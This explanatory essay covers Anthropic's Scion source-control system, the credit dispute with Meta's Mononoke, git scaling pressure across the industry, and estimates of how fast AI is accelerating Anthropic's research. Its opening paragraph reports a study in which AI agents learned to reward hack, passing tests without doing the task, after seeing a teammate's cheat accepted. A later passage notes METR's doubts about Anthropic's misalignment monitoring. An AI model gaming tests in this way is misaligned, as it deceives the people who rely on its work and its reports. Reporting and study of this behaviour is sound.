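Shared blind spots are a problem even when every model is trying to do good work, but models also sometimes cheat, for example by passing a test without doing the task it was meant to check. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, November 2026) tested whether agents learn this from one another, in 17 preregistered experiments on six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted, and the habit carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

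Agents at Anthropic also work with code that other agents wrote, and a shortcut that passes review can stay in the code as an example for thousands of later sessions. Anthropic could check whether agents that share code or a task tend to take similar shortcuts, but it hasn't published such a study.

Anthropic says that whether a person read the code is "an imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong and which check would catch it. The Claude Code team has people review the riskiest changes and treats rising revert or incident rates as a sign that it has cut human review too far.

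METR examined that judgment in October, in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

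## The dispute over credit to Meta's engineers, October 2026

Meta started building its own source control software in about 2012 because its monorepo was outgrowing every public system. It decided against splitting up the repository because that would have made it harder for engineers to make broad changes quickly. Its programmers first wrote an extension to Mercurial, then new storage formats, network protocols and algorithms. By 2022 the resulting system, Sapling, served a repository with tens of millions of files, commits and branches.

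One problem they had to solve was competition for the main branch. Ordinary Mercurial, like git, normally accepts a new commit on a shared branch only if its author started from the branch's latest version. Otherwise the author has to fetch the newer commits, rebase and try again. Each successful attempt has to begin after the previous one has finished, so if an attempt takes 30 seconds, the branch can accept at most 86,400 / 30 = 2,880 changes a day, however many engineers are waiting. Anthropic averaged nearly that many a day in May 2026.

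Meta, then called Facebook, moved the rebase to the server, which already had the latest version, so an author could send a change just once. Durham Goode, the longest-serving member of the source control team, explained the method in a 2017 talk, *Scaling Mercurial at Facebook*. According to typesanitizer, the talk also covered keeping commits in large-scale object storage and answering history queries on the server instead of on engineers' machines.

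In those years the company built Mononoke, a server written in Rust. Paharia led the team effort on its data model in 2018. In Mercurial, a changeset (its word for a commit) lists the files that changed and points to a manifest, which lists every file in that version. A server that rebases a change has to produce the new manifest before it can accept the change, and other changes wait in the meantime. Mononoke's unit of work, the Bonsai changeset, has no such pointer, so the server can accept it first and build the full listings later, as Scion does.

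Paharia calls this model "wildly contrarian" for its time, because nearly everyone else followed git. Several layers of management at Meta wanted it justified, although senior managers rarely look at a system's data model. The team also had to work out how to rebase changes in the new format, and Paharia believes the team's algorithm was new. Goode's talk shows that the general idea of rebasing on the server was older. The Mononoke team had also studied earlier systems, including Google's SrcFS and the write-ahead logs in databases.

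### What Paharia objected to

Paharia pointed out the resemblance on social media on 13 October, the day Anthropic published its post, and explained it on sunshowers the next day. Paharia complained that Anthropic had credited Sapling only for "hard-won lessons" and had not mentioned Mononoke, which in Paharia's view "borders on plagiarism". Paharia did not object to Anthropic copying the design, and wrote that the spread of good ideas was part of the reason for releasing the code.

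The first post left open the possibility that Claude had reproduced Mononoke's design without anyone at Anthropic recognizing it, since Mononoke's code is public and language models have very probably trained on it. Paharia argues that this makes credit more important, and also easier to give because engineers can ask a model where a design comes from. When asked about prior art, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both pointed directly to Mononoke.

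Some readers replied that derived data is only another name for an index, which is a familiar idea. Paharia answered on sunshowers on 15 October that the resemblance covers the entire data model and several structures around it:

| Part of the system | Mononoke | Scion | How unusual it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | Bonsai changeset, with its parents, the changed files and hashes of their contents | Changeset with the same parts | Rare, since most systems follow git |
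| Derived data | Indexes for blame, comparing versions and other jobs, eight in all by 2022 | Indexes for blame, path history and other jobs | Indexes are common, but the name and the way of explaining them also match |
| Server interface | Programs can query and change the repository through the server | The same | Older systems had it too, and Paharia claims no novelty |

The matching unit of work is the strongest evidence, because any team that adopted the changeset would have needed indexes and ended up building a blame index.

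The shared vocabulary is weaker evidence. "Changeset" is a standard Mercurial term, and database engineers also use "derived data" for anything a program can recompute from its main records. Paharia points out that "Scion" is roughly "Bonsai" with the syllables reversed and the B dropped, but accepts that this could be a coincidence. The word also means a shoot grafted onto another plant, so it is a natural name for software that organizes code into branches and trees.

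Paharia gives two examples of teams that faced similar problems but chose different designs. Cursor's git storage is based on similar insights but differs in many design decisions, and Lore, a version control system from Epic Games, is much less similar to Mononoke than Scion is. Cursor is the weaker comparison because its system has to work with standard git programs, so it could not abandon git's commits. According to *Anthropic Scion*, Anthropic is not releasing its system, so outsiders can only compare the company's description of it with Mononoke's public code.

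### The claim of deliberate copying

The second post is much harsher. Paharia reported receiving private confirmation since the first post that Anthropic had copied Mononoke intentionally and that there was "overlap in personnel" between the two projects. Paharia concluded from this that Anthropic had also left out the credit on purpose.

Paharia gives no name or document for the confirmation, so readers can't check it. The public evidence makes borrowing likely even without the confirmation. The data models match, the code was available to anyone, and Anthropic's mention of Sapling shows that its team had looked at Meta's work. If people from Meta's team worked on Scion, borrowing is close to certain. But shared staff would not prove that anyone meant to hide the design's origin, because one engineer could knowingly reuse a design and a colleague could then write a careless blog post about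 it.

The name "Sapling" may have caused some of the dispute because it can mean either the client program or the whole system, including the server. Meta's 2022 announcement uses it both ways and describes the server as a "scalable, distributed source control Rust service" without calling it Mononoke. An author at Anthropic could have followed that usage in good faith. Paharia replies that anyone from Meta's source control team would know the difference, which is a good argument if such a person wrote or checked the post.

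Even so, the credit was inadequate. Readers who saw Sapling thanked for its lessons would have understood that Meta once had a similar problem, but not that Scion's basic unit of data closely matched one of Meta's. Anthropic also presented the design as its answer to what source control would look like if its designers assumed from the start that agents were always online. After reading the first version, Newman believed that Anthropic had built Scion "from scratch, using a completely different architecture".

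Paharia thought the post gave the impression that Claude had designed the system. In the post's opening, Anthropic made a narrower claim, crediting "Claude's ability to write code" for the speed of the work. But the post didn't name Mononoke, so readers had little reason to distinguish writing the code from inventing the design.

### Anthropic's update

Anthropic revised the post on 15 October, explaining at the top that it had added "more detail on the projects that pioneered many of the techniques" in Scion. The addition includes a footnote that names Mononoke and the Bonsai data model, according to *Anthropic Scion*. Paharia had seen no change when writing the second post that day, and typesanitizer says the credit came after Paharia's blog reached the front page of Hacker News. Public criticism probably prompted the revision.

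The footnote gives Paharia much of what the complaint asked for. Paharia had wanted the passage about changesets to name Bonsai changesets as what Anthropic had copied. Anthropic acknowledges in the footnote that other projects "pioneered" the techniques, but does not say that its team copied them.

The company seems to have answered mainly through this edit. Nick G, the Scion engineer whose Hacker News reply Willison quotes, was explaining why Scion lacks offline support, not where its design came from.

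Paharia ended the second post by saying that the default assumption would now be that Anthropic's public engineering presentations are largely "bad-faith ripoffs". One case is weak support for such a broad conclusion, especially a case that the company at least partly corrected within two days. The delay still mattered, because Newman and others had published their assessments of the project by then.

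Fuller credit would have taken Anthropic a sentence or two, and others in this field give it routinely. In its announcement, Meta thanks the Mercurial community for its collaboration and inspiration in Sapling's early years. Typesanitizer mentions a smaller case, git-absorb, a tool that works out which earlier commits a set of fixes belongs to. Its author says near the top of the documentation that a Mercurial command, `hg absorb`, was the key inspiration.

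### Which parts are common, borrowed and new

Typesanitizer, who never worked at Facebook but spent dozens of hours studying Mononoke and a few other storage systems, described Scion's changesets as "Copied from Mononoke." This judgment is not fully independent, since typesanitizer had read Paharia's posts first, but it is still useful because typesanitizer knew Mononoke well enough to disagree.

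The unequal roles of client and server, by contrast, are common knowledge in typesanitizer's view. Anthropic was writing for a broader audience, so it had good reason to explain such things, but typesanitizer objects that it didn't separate them from what was new. In an academic paper, they would go in a background section, where readers wouldn't mistake them for results.

Goode's talk shows that more parts of Scion's design were not new. Server-side rebasing, commits in object storage and history queries on the server had all been public for nine years. By 2022, Sapling also had sparse and virtual working copies, and its client downloaded almost no history when cloning a repository.

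Scion differs from Meta's system most clearly in what Anthropic left out. Sapling keeps some ability to work offline, including making commits, whereas Scion creates commits only on the server. Meta's repository has tens of millions of branches, while Anthropic discourages almost all branches. Both choices make Scion simpler, and their drawbacks matter less when the main user is Claude. Scion's team also had to make the design work with Google's Spanner and handle 25 million checkouts a day. Scion is therefore best understood as a simplified adaptation of Meta's data model for a company whose code comes mostly from agents.

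### What reuse means for the five-month claim

Paharia thinks the borrowing makes Anthropic's achievement "significantly less impressive", because a model that designs a distributed system, builds it and deals with every problem of running it in production has done more than one that rebuilds a system Meta spent ten years on. Paharia still calls a five-month rebuild "quite an achievement", and was surprised that Anthropic hadn't simply said it had rebuilt Meta's system.

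Reusing a design removes the risk of choosing the wrong one, a mistake that can set a team back years. In 2018, Meta's managers could not know whether Bonsai would work. By 2026 it had been running for most of a decade, well beyond the limits its designers had in mind. Anthropic's team could start from that record and see which indexes such a system needs, instead of discovering them as queries ran slowly.

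Public code has another benefit when an AI model does the programming. Anthropic's engineers could have asked Claude how Mononoke handles a difficult rebase, or loaded the same history into Mononoke and Scion and compared the results. Nobody has reported that they did either, but it would have made part of an open-ended design problem checkable. Claude's rewrite of the ingestion pipeline was also a task with checkable answers, and it went well.

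A developer with no access to Scion's code had built gitai, an open-source imitation, within eleven days of Anthropic's post. This shows how quickly others can follow a published design, though nobody has demonstrated gitai under a load like Anthropic's.

A borrowed design helps least with that load. Mononoke's code contains fixes for faults that Meta encountered in production, but many faults depend on a company's own hardware, storage services and habits, and Anthropic still had to find those itself. It also had to build Antique and the other tools, and to move every test job, research job and agent off git while the number of merges kept rising. Of Newman's four phases, reuse shortens design the most and migration hardly at all.

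Facebook's move to Mercurial is therefore a fairer comparison than Google's four years on Piper. Facebook also took a system that others had proved and adapted it to its own monorepo. The move took about two years, nearly five times as long as Anthropic's. The comparison is rough because Facebook spent some of that time deciding what to do, and its project didn't include a new review tool.

If some of Scion's engineers had worked on Mononoke, a fair estimate of how long the project would have taken without AI is even shorter. They would have known the design's weak points from the start and might have finished in a year, which would halve the speed-up attributable to AI. Another company would also find the project harder to repeat, because it could buy the same models but would still have to hire people with that experience.

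Reworking a proven design is also a normal part of engineering. Paharia says "the vast majority" of what they do as an engineer is borrowing existing work and adapting it to new settings. Scion is good evidence of how fast a small team with agents can now do such work at large scale, but much weaker evidence that the same team could have invented Bonsai in five months if Meta had never built it.

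## Whether other organisations face the same limit

Huxiu reported on 14 October that Anthropic expects other companies to reach the same limit in six to 12 months, which means between April and October 2027. Anthropic published Scion's design with this in mind but doesn't plan to sell the software. Scion wouldn't suit every outside user because, as Newman points out, it relies on everyone working for one company and having a continuous connection to its network.

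Huxiu describes the wall as including code review and testing as well as source control, and the forecast does not specify a minimum company size. It could therefore come true for many companies that never need to leave git. Anthropic sells the model that would produce much of the extra code, so it has a commercial interest in the prediction.

### The load on GitHub

GitHub has the best public figures, because it hosts code for so much of the software industry. According to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*, the service reached 7.4 billion commits a month in 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. It needed 4 million more processor cores and 160 petabytes more storage to handle the increase.

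Sixfold growth in a year means doubling every 4.6 months. In August, *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* (Campbell, 2026) reported a slightly faster rate. Merges at Anthropic doubled about every three months in the spring and every five or six weeks in the summer, so GitHub as a whole is growing quickly, but much more slowly than Anthropic.

Older counts of GitHub's commits don't fit this series. *GitHub，被AI 打穿了* (宇航猿, June 2026) gave about a billion commits for all of 2025, but the later figures imply more than a billion in a single month of that year. The two series must count different things, so combining them would give a wrong growth rate.

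Agents do a growing share of the work. GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), links record numbers of commits and pushes (uploads of new commits) to developers building with agents. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, takes that September figure from the report, which also shows that agents' share of all pull requests rose from 17% in March to over 40% in September. If people opened the same number in both months, agents' pull requests more than tripled and the total rose by about 40%. Rojas calls coding with agents the default way of writing software on GitHub, but people still seem to open more than half of the pull requests.

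GitHub has struggled under the load. On 17 August it had an outage of more than seven hours, during which uploads stalled, tests hung and pull requests couldn't merge, according to 新智元's *一个月73.8亿次提交！GitHub被AI代码挤爆，增配400万核还不够* (2026). Campbell reports that a new traffic peak had caused "capacity failures". GitHub promises its business customers 99.9% availability, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month, so this outage used up nearly ten months' allowance. *GitHub availability report* (Oleksy, 2026) lists eight more incidents of degraded service in October.

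These outages are weaker evidence about git itself. GitHub had at least eight major incidents in the first three months of 2026, and those that 宇航猿 describes began in other parts of the service:

- On 2 February, a fault at the cloud provider Azure stopped GitHub Actions, the company's CI service, for nearly four hours.
- On 9 February, a database that handles logins was overloaded. Two days earlier, engineers had shortened the refresh time of a cache of user settings from 12 hours to two, which squeezed the same rewriting work into a sixth of the time.
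- On 5 March, a fault in a cluster running Redis, a fast data store, kept 95% of Actions workflows from starting within five minutes.

Vlad Fedorov, GitHub's chief technology officer, named rapid growth in load as one of three underlying causes. The others were services that depended too closely on each other and poor protection against badly behaved clients. GitHub decided to redesign its systems for 30 times the load.

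GitHub's load is also easier to divide than Anthropic's, because GitHub can put different repositories on different servers. Its 7.4 billion monthly commits come to almost 250 million a day, but if ten million repositories shared them equally, each would get only about 25 a day. Anthropic's mirrors all had to copy the same repository, so adding servers also added work.

Testing may become a problem for more companies than source control does. GitHub Actions ran 500 million minutes of jobs a week in 2023, a billion in 2025 and 2.1 billion in one week of early 2026. During that week, an average of more than 200,000 jobs were running at any moment.

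### What other AI companies use

OpenAI's reported alternative to GitHub would replace a host and not necessarily git, so the project doesn't show that OpenAI has outgrown git.

Meta's *Branching in a Sapling monorepo* (2025) confirms that Sapling runs the company's monorepo. Sapling and Google's Piper date from before agents wrote much code, so their history doesn't show how much sooner a monorepo outgrows the usual tools when agents write code. Google, Meta and OpenAI don't seem to have published merge counts comparable to Anthropic's.

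Several of these companies still take an interest in git. Typesanitizer, the Databricks engineer, attended the Git Merge 2026 conference, which OpenAI, Google, GitHub and Cursor helped sponsor. Many of Meta's source control engineers also attended, but typesanitizer saw nobody from Anthropic. But sponsors may mainly want to recruit or advertise, so their sponsorship is weak evidence about their own repositories.

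A single programmer with a few agents can run into a different problem with git. In *Parallel Agents ❤️ Sapling*, ezyang describes running three agents on a stack of changes, each building on the one before. One agent revises a data definition, another adds a rule that checks the data, and the third extends a test of the whole program. When the first agent finishes, the other two are working from an outdated version.

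Sapling rebases the later changes automatically and remembers which new version replaced each old one. It leaves the other agents' working copies alone, so files don't change while an agent is using them. When an agent is ready, one command moves its working copy to the latest version and keeps its unfinished edits. Ezyang writes that git "does terribly" at this. The git add-on git-branchless was meant to provide a similar workflow, but ezyang found it unreliable.

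This is a fault in how git handles dependent changes, and it can appear in a small repository with three agents. Faster servers wouldn't fix it, but a programmer can avoid much of it by giving the agents unrelated tasks.

### New designs for different problems

Cursor has faced heavier use of its own monorepo "for many months" and kept git. By Cursor's measurements, its new storage system, Continuity, can accept up to 120 pushes a second on standard cloud storage and more than 300 on faster cloud storage. Anthropic merged about one change every three seconds on its busiest day, so even at ten pushes per merge, it would need fewer than four pushes a second.

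Git can therefore take in changes fast enough for Anthropic if the storage behind it is good, though sending out copies is harder. Cursor says the number of clones its system can serve grows in proportion to the number of servers, and it has tested this with up to 100 servers. But each clone is still an ordinary git clone, and at Anthropic even a clone without the history would be about 25 GB.

Cursor also describes the opposite problem, in which agents create huge numbers of small repositories and often soon abandon them. The usual hosting design keeps at least three synchronized copies of each repository, so a million abandoned repositories leave at least three million copies on servers. Continuity can delete the server copies of an idle repository and restore them when someone needs it again. A company whose agents work this way could put great strain on its host even if none of its repositories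 is large.

Epic Games, which makes the game Fortnite, designed Lore for repositories that mix code with very large files. Git stores multi-gigabyte files through a separate system, LFS, and Epic objects in *The Lore Version Control System* that this makes them an exception instead of a normal part of the repository. Lore splits large files into chunks and stores each chunk once. If the chunks average 1 MB, an artist who changes one detail in a 4 GB scene may need to upload only one or two megabytes.

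Lore cuts some types of file at points that depend on their contents, so if someone adds one byte at the start of the scene, most of the later chunks stay the same and don't need uploading again. If the cuts were at fixed distances, that byte would shift everything after it and change all 4,000 chunks.

Lore and Scion both have a central server and let clients fetch data only when they need it, but only Lore lets users commit and create branches offline. Epic's document is a draft about the "theoretical design", and its figures, such as files of a terabyte and thousands of simultaneous users, are goals rather than test results. Lore would help a game studio more than a company whose main problem is millions of test jobs reading small text files.

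Zed, which makes a code editor, announced DeltaDB in *Software Is Made Between Commits*, published on 11 June 2026. DeltaDB saves every edit made between commits and the conversation between person and agent that produced it, neither of which git records. For example, a reader could select a line that sets a 60-second wait and find the discussion in which someone asked for it, whereas git would show only the commit and its message.

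That could help with the conflict in which one author changes a wait to 60 seconds and another changes it to 20, because an agent choosing between them could look up why each author wanted the change. DeltaDB also lets several people and agents edit the same files at once and combines their edits automatically. Everyone ends up with the same text, but the program may still not work, so tests remain necessary.

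Zed said a beta version of DeltaDB was a few weeks away and gave no figures for speed or storage. The company intends to keep git and CI for running checks and exchanging code with others. DeltaDB would make a company record more data, so it wouldn't have reduced the load on Anthropic's servers.

### How far most companies are from Anthropic's load

Anthropic accepts that git's design is right for "the vast majority of repositories", in a passage Newman quotes. The load that test jobs would cause if each downloaded all the current files is:

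traffic per day = merges × checkouts per merge × size of a working copy

Anthropic makes 800 checkouts per merge, and each copy is 25 GB. Multiplying these by the number of merges on September's busiest day gives the company's figure of 600 petabytes. The same calculation for May, when Anthropic was already leaving git and averaged 2,500 merges a day, gives 50 petabytes. The table shows how long two imaginary organisations would take to reach 50 petabytes a day if only their merges grew. The large company's 150 checkouts per merge match the number of CI runs per pull request in GitHub's own merge queue, and the other inputs are guesses.

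| | Large company | Team of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Merges a day | 1,000 | 100 |
| Checkouts per merge | 150 | 50 |
| Working copy | 5 GB | 0.5 GB |
| Traffic a day | 750 TB | 2.5 TB |
| Time to reach 50 PB at GitHub's rate of growth | 28 months | 5.5 years |
| Time to reach 50 PB at Anthropic's summer rate | 8 months | 18 months |

The large company fits Anthropic's forecast only if its merges grow as fast as Anthropic's did in the summer. It would then be merging about 67,000 changes a day, more than twice Anthropic's September peak. To fit the forecast, the small team would need to merge two million changes a day, or 40,000 per member, which isn't believable. The team's current traffic of 2.5 terabytes a day is well within what one ordinary server can send.

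Companies would reach the limit sooner with larger repositories and more tests, and later if they used the standard remedies for git. The forecast still looks too early for most companies. It is more plausible for the few that already have a monorepo tens of gigabytes in size and run hundreds of test jobs for each change. Some of those have already had trouble, including Datadog, whose engineers solved it with better git mirrors.

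This calculation depends heavily on Anthropic's use of a single monorepo. If a company divides 25 GB of code evenly among 100 repositories, a job that needs only one of them downloads 250 MB. The company loses the convenience of a single version of its shared code, and an agent that changes a common function may have to open pull requests in dozens of repositories. But many companies already work this way, and they would have little reason to merge their repositories while agents are adding to the load.

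Many organisations also have users who can't rely on a central server. Newman notes that git serves people in separate organisations who may exchange code only once every few years. An open-source project can't expect all its contributors to use one company's network, and some secure sites have no outside connection. A company with a small infrastructure team may prefer slow checkouts to a system that stops everyone's work when it fails.

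Many companies may reach the limit of their budget for tests and coding agents before they reach the limit of git. At 800 checkouts per merge, a company with 1,000 merges a day would have to pay for machines to run up to 800,000 test jobs daily. Most companies also buy their agents' work from someone else, whereas Anthropic runs its own model. GitHub announced in 2026 that it would charge for its coding assistant, Copilot, according to use, so its customers now pay more when their agents do more.

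## What the growth in code shows about the speed of AI research

According to Anthropic's headline figures, the company merged twelve times as many changes a day in September 2026 as in May, but its research sped up by far less. The best outside estimate is that its models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had before. Research also depends on ideas, experiments and computing power, so an increase in code alone rarely speeds it up by the same factor.

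### Why merges are a poor measure of research

A monorepo mixes research code with products and internal tools, and the daily count gives every change the same weight.

Some merges only fix problems caused by earlier ones. Suppose a researcher merges a new way to score models, a test fails an hour later, and agents merge two fixes. The merge count rises by three for one useful change. Anthropic now does more of its testing after the merge, so more fixes probably appear as separate merges than before. Authors may also be dividing their work into smaller changes than they did in May.

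The count also rises when merging gets cheaper. If a small clean-up takes an hour of an engineer's time and costs $150, it is worth doing only when it saves more than that. If an agent can do it for $2, every clean-up worth between $2 and $150 becomes worth doing. There may be thousands of these, and together they may be worth less than a handful of changes that the engineers would have made anyway.

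Kwa describes this effect at METR, whose staff now generate a lot of "barely useful" code that they would never have written by hand. AI rarely makes such code more than 25 times faster to produce, so Kwa argues that, if people spend their time sensibly, it must be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as core code that would take equally long to write by hand.

The number of merges can also understate how much research is done. A researcher who tries fifty ideas in private checkouts and merges the one that works adds only one merge, no matter how much faster the work on the other forty-nine became.

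Redwood Research raised a similar problem with the share of code that AI writes. Nobody knows how to convert that share, or the number of merges, into a speed-up for engineers, though some versions of both measures have a little predictive value.

### The bottleneck calculation

Even if every extra merge were useful research code, the rest of the work would hold research back. If coding takes a share p of the time and becomes k times faster, the whole job becomes faster by:

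S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

Suppose coding is 30% of research time and becomes 12 times faster. Then the overall speed-up, S, is 1 / (0.7 + 0.025), or about 1.38. In a ten-day project, three days of coding shrink to a quarter of a day, and the other seven days don't change. Even instant coding would raise S only to 1.43, so in this example the 12-fold increase already provides most of the possible gain from faster coding.

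The usual reply is that AI speeds up the other seven days too. In the Scion post, Anthropic says that Claude can "autonomously iterate on research loops". A research loop means choosing something to try, writing the code, running the experiment, reading the results and choosing again. The table shows an imaginary project in which AI takes on more of the loop:

| Days spent on | Before AI | Coding 12× faster | Analysis 4× faster too | Planning 2× faster too |
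|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Analysing results | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Deciding what to try | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Waiting for experiments | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 7.25 | 5.75 | 4.75 |
| Speed-up | | 1.4× | 1.7× | 2.1× |

The reply is right but incomplete. A modest amount of help with analysis and planning matters more here than any further gain in coding, but three days of waiting limit the speed-up to 3.3 times, even if AI does everything else instantly. Scion barely affects that wait, since cutting a checkout from five minutes to a few seconds saves about 0.1% of a three-day experiment.

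Researchers have also changed which projects they do and how they do them, which the formula doesn't account for. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. While waiting three days for an experiment, a researcher can start five others if there are enough chips to run them.

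Kwa turns this into an argument for a larger speed-up. If every project needed a fixed amount of code, 1.4 times as many projects would produce only 1.4 times as much code. Anthropic's output per person rose much more than that, so its researchers must be using extra code in place of other work, or else producing a lot of code with little value. Kwa's simplest model allows the first:

research output = C^a × N^(1−a)

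Here C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, and a is the share of time that coding took before AI. Kwa sets a at one half and uses Anthropic's eightfold rise in lines of code per person, which gives √8, or about 2.8. If coding took 30% of the time and the amount of code rose twelvefold, the result is 2.1, compared with 1.4 from the bottleneck formula. After allowing for wordy and low-value code, Kwa thinks coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

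Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, pointed out that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 2.5-fold. The square root of 2.5 is only 1.6. The dispute is about the value of the extra code, which counts of lines or merges don't measure.

Faster researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that making all of a lab's staff four times as fast would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast. It guesses that staff had actually become about 1.55 times as fast.

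### METR's assessment of November 2026

A more direct approach is to measure how fast the models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this with unusually good access to the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. The evaluators had access from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. Together they did the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

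METR's access was limited. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one member of its team during this period, and that the member declined. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

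METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR plotted each model's score against the date when most Anthropic employees could use it, including models the company never released. The slope since October 2025 was 1.9 times as steep as the slope from March 2024 to October 2025, or roughly two years of progress at the old rate in one year. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio was 1.5 to 2.8.

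That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied the assumed distribution of task difficulty and other choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations for this drop are that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

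Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The link between such tasks and open-ended work is uncertain, and Anthropic's models now score so high on many of the benchmarks that little further improvement can be measured.

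The published estimate of 1.9 is based on what the models can do, not on merges or lines of code, so it is a useful check on the merge record. METR's summary of its evidence, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists training metrics, computing power, benchmark scores, analyses of AI speed-ups, forecasts and interviews. Code counts may have played a part in the speed-up analyses or in evidence that Anthropic redacted.

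The check suggests a very loose connection between merges and model improvement. Weekday merges rose about 17-fold between January and early September, while the pace of improvement roughly doubled. This comparison may slightly understate the connection, because most of the growth in merges came after May and a model takes months to develop. Code merged in August could hardly have affected scores by October. If the summer's merges did speed up research, the effect should show in models that appear in 2027.

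METR says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic made the redactions because the material could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said many of its conclusions matched his own.

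Readers can therefore examine the weaker part of the case, the benchmark trend, but have to trust METR on the stronger part. METR acknowledges that it has some incentive to stay on good terms with the companies that give it access, but it also published its complaint about the redactions, which is a reason to trust it.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, it would have risen to only about 1.2 without AI. METR calls this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also thinks causes other than AI played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

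One such cause could be a change in training. After METR's report came out, nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress had also sped up about twofold, in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI introduced reasoning models then, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents at the time, because they were not good enough. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount a year later, so it may simply have adopted the same kind of training later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, also credits reasoning models for the acceleration it found in three of four measures.

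This is the best public argument against METR's 80%. It explains why including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4: OpenAI's earlier acceleration makes the older trend steeper. It also fits METR's view of late 2025. To reply, METR would have to explain why the faster pace continued through October 2026, and Anthropic redacted that reasoning.

The shape of the trend is also open to dispute. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a one-time jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, which made the slope after the jump 1.63 times the slope before it. A bigger model could explain the jump, but a steeper slope needs a continuing cause. Newer unreleased models make a jump alone unlikely, but a jump with a smaller acceleration fits quite well.

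Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the acceleration but divides the credit differently. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Experiments also need computing power, however, and a company whose researchers can suddenly test more ideas has good reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a model from Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt:

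software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI doubles the labor and the company also doubles its compute, research progresses twice as fast. Doubling the labor alone would make it 1.46 times as fast, so AI accounts for less than half of the gain. Tadepalli's estimate of AI's share at Anthropic is also below 50%.

Tadepalli infers what Anthropic did from its incentives, without access to the company's compute records. The division of credit between compute and AI also depends partly on definitions. If the company bought the extra chips because AI had given it more ideas to test, the purchase was an effect of AI too. The distinction still matters for regulators, because a limit on experiment compute would slow research much more if Tadepalli is right than if AI labor accounts for nearly all the progress.

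### What a doubling requires of researchers

If AI did double the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) derives this step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this to 2 to 3 because of the uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.
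2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments does not speed up, labor has to rise by the square of the improvement, or 4 to 9 times.
3. The easiest improvements go first. After months of faster progress, each new one takes more work, so the labor speed-up needed by now may be about 10 times.

Cotra uses "10 times" to mean that each researcher can do everything, including thinking, reading and writing, ten times as fast, which is worth more than a team of ten. The result is close to the average speed-up of about 12 times that Anthropic's staff said they got from the best internal model, in informal Slack polls in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence because staff voted with emoji and were judging their own productivity.

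The first step depends on how much of past progress came from algorithms. If a share s came from algorithms and the rest from compute, algorithms now have to improve (1 + s) / s times as fast. Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3 corresponds to s between one half and two thirds.

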